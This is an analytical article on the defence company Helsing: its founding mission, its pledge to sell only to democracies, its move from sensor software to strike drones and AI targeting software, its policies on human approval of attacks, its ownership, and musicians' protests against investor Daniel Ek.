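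Scherf told Ukrinform in 2025 that the founders already believed Europe's democracies were under attack when they met in 2020. Resilience Media's *Trust in today's national security ecosystem; and democracies worth protecting* quotes him telling a conference that the founders shared one conviction, that democracies are worth protecting. He added that democracies had faced few challenges for 30 years.

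These recollections were published years later. The launch statements that Silicon Canals quoted in November 2021 do not name an adversary or mention Russia or Crimea. A young company hoping for government contracts may have had good reasons to leave these out, so the omission is not evidence against the founders' account, though little besides their own word supports it.

At the launch, Scherf said that democracies were "struggling to attain information advantage" although they had more and more data, and called this "fundamentally a technology problem". Reil's example of Crimea fits this poorly, because Western governments knew in 2014 that Russia had taken it, and better software would not have given them the will to respond. The founders could reply that governments act more boldly when they trust their armed forces. Scherf has since made a similar point, calling restraint without the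 ability to act "nothing more than weakness".

Helsing's case for ownership was partly ethical. On an early version of its website, the company argued that open societies that care about ethics cannot leave advanced defence technology to third parties, and that democracies need control over the trade-offs involved. In a December 2024 episode of the 20VC podcast, *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder*, Reil argued that Europe's biggest problem was a lack of ambition, not of capital.

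Helsing's first product was a software platform that combined readings from several sensors. A camera and a radar each give a partial view, and a busy crew has to piece the two together. The software was to run directly on the vehicle and merge the readings as they arrived into a single picture of the crew's surroundings. The company said it had designed the AI to be traceable and explainable, so that users could check how it reached its results.

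### Which countries count as democracies

Helsing's launch announcement said the company would "focus on serving countries which meet the highest democratic standards", a high bar that still left room for exceptions. Munich Startup reported at the time that Helsing sold exclusively to liberal democracies, and this stricter version of the pledge is the one that lasted.

The three founders make the final decision on each country. According to Contrary Research, the company at first used the Economist's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. The index did not settle borderline cases or cover the moral standards a country follows in war. Helsing now also holds ethics workshops so all employees can contribute to the decision.

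Helsing's current statement of purpose, *Dedication To Mission*, refers to "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for choosing customer countries and states that the company's internal ethics processes must be transparent and standardised. But it gives no indicators, minimum score or list of approved countries, so an outsider cannot check whether a decision followed the guidelines.

Other companies have been more specific. A senior partner at McKinsey, Scherf's former employer, said the firm does not work for defence agencies in countries that score below six on the same index, according to the Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. Enterprise reported that the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch chose its customer countries based on NATO membership or equivalent status, Transparency International's corruption index and the democracy index.

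Ukraine shows why Helsing might not want a fixed threshold. The index scored it below six in every edition from 2021 to 2024 and classed it as a hybrid regime, between a democracy and an authoritarian state. McKinsey's rule and Heckler & Koch's NATO criterion would both have excluded it, though many people would think it right to help an elected government resist an invasion. Since Ukraine hardly meets "the highest democratic standards", Helsing must have used its own judgement to accept it, and the people who exercise that judgement own much of the company and profit from its sales.

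On the public record, Helsing has kept the pledge. Contrary Research listed its customers in 2025 as Germany, Ukraine and Estonia, none of them an authoritarian state. The pledge has probably been easy to keep so far, because European governments have been spending heavily on defence and Germany requires export licences for weapons anyway. *Dedication To Mission* contains no rule for two harder cases: a customer that stops being democratic after buying Helsing's technology, and a democracy that fights a war with little regard for civilians.

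### From assisting officers to finding targets

Munich Startup wrote in 2021 that Helsing's AI was meant to help officers analyse a situation, not to identify military targets itself. This was the journalist's summary rather than a quoted promise. It matches the product Helsing was describing at the time, but not what the company sells now.

In December 2024 Helsing announced the HX-2, a drone that flies into its target and explodes. According to Contrary Research, its onboard AI can search for targets, recognise them again and attack them even without a data connection. For critical decisions, Helsing keeps an operator "in or on the loop". An operator in the loop has to approve an attack before it happens, while one on the loop supervises the machine and can step in.

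Simon Brünjes, who heads Helsing's work on land warfare, described a stricter rule at a press day in July 2025. According to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), he said a person has to approve each attack. If a drone loses contact, it aborts the attack and returns to where it last had a connection, and a person decides again. Brünjes had seen targets near the front line that were also close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a human to decide in such places.

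According to Ukrinform's report from the same event, Brünjes confirmed that a drone could technically find and strike a target after losing its signal, but said Helsing was not providing this capability to Ukrainian forces "at this time". Ukrinform also reported that once an operator has identified a target and authorised the strike, the drone can complete it even if jamming cuts the connection. The operator therefore decides whether to attack, but cannot always call the attack off.

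Brünjes said the rule would be "a different question" in a full-scale war with Russia or China, because a side that held back on moral grounds might lose to one that did not. The quoted phrase is Resilience Media's paraphrase and may not be his exact wording. He was speaking in a discussion with journalists as the head of one division, not setting out formal company policy.

His argument has some force. If jamming regularly cut the link to Helsing's drones while enemy drones attacked without human approval, an army that insisted on approval could lose people and ground. But Brünjes had justified human control by pointing to the civilians living near the front in Ukraine. NATO countries resisting a Russian invasion would probably also be fighting among their own towns, so that reason would still apply in the war for which he was willing to reconsider the rule.

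In November 2026 Helsing presented Clarity, which hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) describes as software for recognising and assigning targets. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, search sensor feeds, public sources and written reports for military equipment and positions. Clarity then prepares the information a weapon needs. According to Stanciuc's *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'* (2026), an operator reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises every hand-off to a weapon. The software records each decision and the name of the person who made it.

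Helsing did not name any military customers for Clarity or say when it would enter service (EconoTimes, *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can yet judge how the human review of targets works in practice. Linnemann (2026) pointed out in *Clarity* that logging names makes it possible to trace who made a mistake, but leaves open how much of the responsibility falls on the operator.

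Helsing is aware that approval can become a formality. It writes in *Dedication To Mission* that people's ability to scrutinise AI depends on their workload and fatigue, how reliable the AI seems, and the design of the interface. An operator who has seen the system identify a hundred targets correctly may barely check the next one.

Careful review would not necessarily need many people. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that its own combat system, DELTA, helps target more than 2,000 enemy assets a day. Spending five minutes checking each would take about 170 hours, or about 20 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could spare that many, but Helsing markets Clarity for its speed, and commanders under attack will be tempted to shorten the checks.

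The company has thus kept a person in charge of authorising attacks, while having AI do much of the work of finding targets. By 2025 Scherf was describing targeting as "the absolute core domain in modern defence".

### European ownership and national control

In 2021, Helsing promised governments control of the technology. Under its multi-domestic approach, each country was to receive "sovereign, national-eyes-only technology access". Helsing later made its European ownership a prominent part of its pitch. At the 2025 press day, Reil said the founders had raised their seed round from European investors and made sure more EU investors joined later rounds. As a result, he said, EU investors still owned 80% of Helsing.

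That figure must include the founders, whose holding companies owned more than 43% in January 2025.

The $1.8 billion Series E of July 2026 brought in a different group of investors. Helsing (2026) named ten, nine of them North American, including the venture firms Dragoneer, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, the banks Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and Canada's public pension fund. The tenth, Plural, was European. Lightspeed co-led the round, according to its legal adviser, White & Case. Dina contrasted Helsing's pitch of sovereignty to European governments with the largely American money in its latest round.

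But the round was too small to end European ownership. The new shares made up about a tenth of the company, so if Europeans had owned 80% before and bought none of the new shares, they would still have owned 72% afterwards. Helsing described itself as "predominantly European-owned" after the round, but gave no percentage.

In May, while the round was still being negotiated, an unnamed source told reporters that Helsing would remain almost 80% European-owned, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Reil's figure unless European investors had increased their share in the meantime or the source counted differently. British shareholders, for example, are European but not in the EU.

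The board did not change with the round. Ek and Tom Enders co-chair it, and the other members are the founders, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg and the retired French general Denis Mercier. Zu Fürstenberg is German but works for General Catalyst, so American investors have some voice. Reil said in 2025 that the founders would never sell Helsing to another company. He had no plans for a stock market listing but did not rule one out, and a listing would make it much harder to control who owns the shares.

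The shareholders' nationality may matter less to a defence ministry than whether the ministry can run the software without the supplier. On this point Helsing has stayed close to its original promise. Clarity runs on the customer's infrastructure, and the customer keeps control of its data, the installed models and how the system operates. This should protect a government better than a European majority among the shareholders would, although the government will still depend on Helsing for updates.

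The company's language has shifted from national to European sovereignty. When Prima Materia led the €600 million Series D, Ek said in Helsing's announcement (2025) that the company embodied the ambition of "Europe's technological sovereignty". The two ideas can conflict, since a British or French minister may not regard software developed in Munich as sovereign. One answer is to build factories in each customer's country, but they need orders from that country. Helsing set up a plant for underwater drones in Plymouth in 2025 and closed it after losing a Royal Navy contract to a competitor.

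### From software to drones and aircraft

On the early version of its website, Helsing described its work with governments and industry as transforming "the capabilities of existing hardware assets". The later version adds "and to deploy our own software-defined hardware". The ethics statement below it did not change, although making a strike drone raises ethical questions that improving someone else's radar does not.

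Helsing has also revised its account of its founding. According to an early mission text published by the World Economic Forum, its founders believed that software, and AI in particular, would be the key capability for protecting liberal democracies. Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) describes the founding belief as being that "AI and mass-manufactured autonomous systems" will be central. Neither the launch announcement nor the early mission text mentions manufacturing, so the newer version attributes a later strategy to the company's founding in 2021.

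The founders attribute the change to the war in Ukraine. Helsing began there by helping to automate the analysis of satellite radar images, then looked at ways to make artillery more accurate. Its Ukrainian partners said they more urgently needed strike drones that could fly 40 to 100 kilometres and withstand jamming. Helsing first put its software into a drone built by a Ukrainian manufacturer, Terminal Autonomy, to create the HF-1. By July 2025, Ukraine had received 1,950 of the 4,000 HF-1s on order. Helsing then designed its own drone, the HX-2, which it makes at its own factory in southern Germany and for which it has an order for 6,000.

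Scherf told Ukrinform that users wanted the new capabilities faster than Helsing could integrate them into existing weapons. This is plausible, given how long the Bundeswehr's large projects take. It also suggests a weakness in the founders' original plan, which Scherf was well placed to see. A company that only improves existing equipment has to move at the pace of those who own and build it.

In June 2025 Helsing agreed to buy the aircraft manufacturer Grob, and in September it presented the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft with a planned take-off weight of four tonnes. It has since added an air defence system called CONTRA. Coulter wrote in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed* (2026) that the company had expanded "aggressively into hardware" over the previous two years. By July 2026 SiliconANGLE was calling the CA-1 Helsing's flagship product (*Defense technology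 startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*, 2026).

Journalists at the 2025 press day asked whether Helsing was losing its focus. Köhler replied that its products share a great deal of technology. For example, the same software runs the company's AI models in the Eurofighter's electronic warfare system and in a small drone. This is a good answer about engineering, but it does not cover factories, supply chains or airframe testing, all of which were new to a company founded by software people.

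The move also complicates relations with manufacturers. Helsing develops AI for Airbus's planned uncrewed aircraft and for Saab's Gripen fighter, and Saab owns shares in Helsing. The CA-1 makes Helsing a potential competitor to both. Those partnerships have continued, so Helsing has added its own products to its 2021 business model without abandoning it.

The decision has paid off commercially. SiliconANGLE reported in May 2026 that Germany had ordered HX-2 drones for €269 million, with an option to spend up to €1.46 billion.

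### The musicians' protests against Ek

The sharpest public criticism of Helsing's mission has come from musicians. When Ek's investment became known in November 2021, some artists on Spotify objected that streaming money was helping to pay for military technology and called for a boycott. According to Munich Startup, Ek had described the company as ambitious and ethical and said it wanted to help society thrive.

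The protests returned on a larger scale after Prima Materia led the Series D in June 2025. By then Helsing was making strike drones, which are harder to defend to sceptics than radar analysis software. Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack were among the bands that decided to take their music off Spotify.

Ek told the *Financial Times* that he expected criticism but was convinced the investment was right for Europe. In the funding announcement, he cited an "urgent need for investments in advanced technologies" to secure Europe's strategic autonomy. In response to claims that its technology was in use in other wars, Helsing said that it supplied only European countries, for deterrence and for defence against Russia's aggression in Ukraine.

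Spotify did not invest in Helsing, so subscription fees do not directly fund its drones, but Ek's fortune comes largely from his Spotify shares, whose value depends on the music the service offers. He had sold more than $800 million worth of them since mid-2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek leads $690m+ funding round*. Helsing's reply addressed where its weapons are used, so it could not satisfy musicians who did not want their work to help finance weapons at all.
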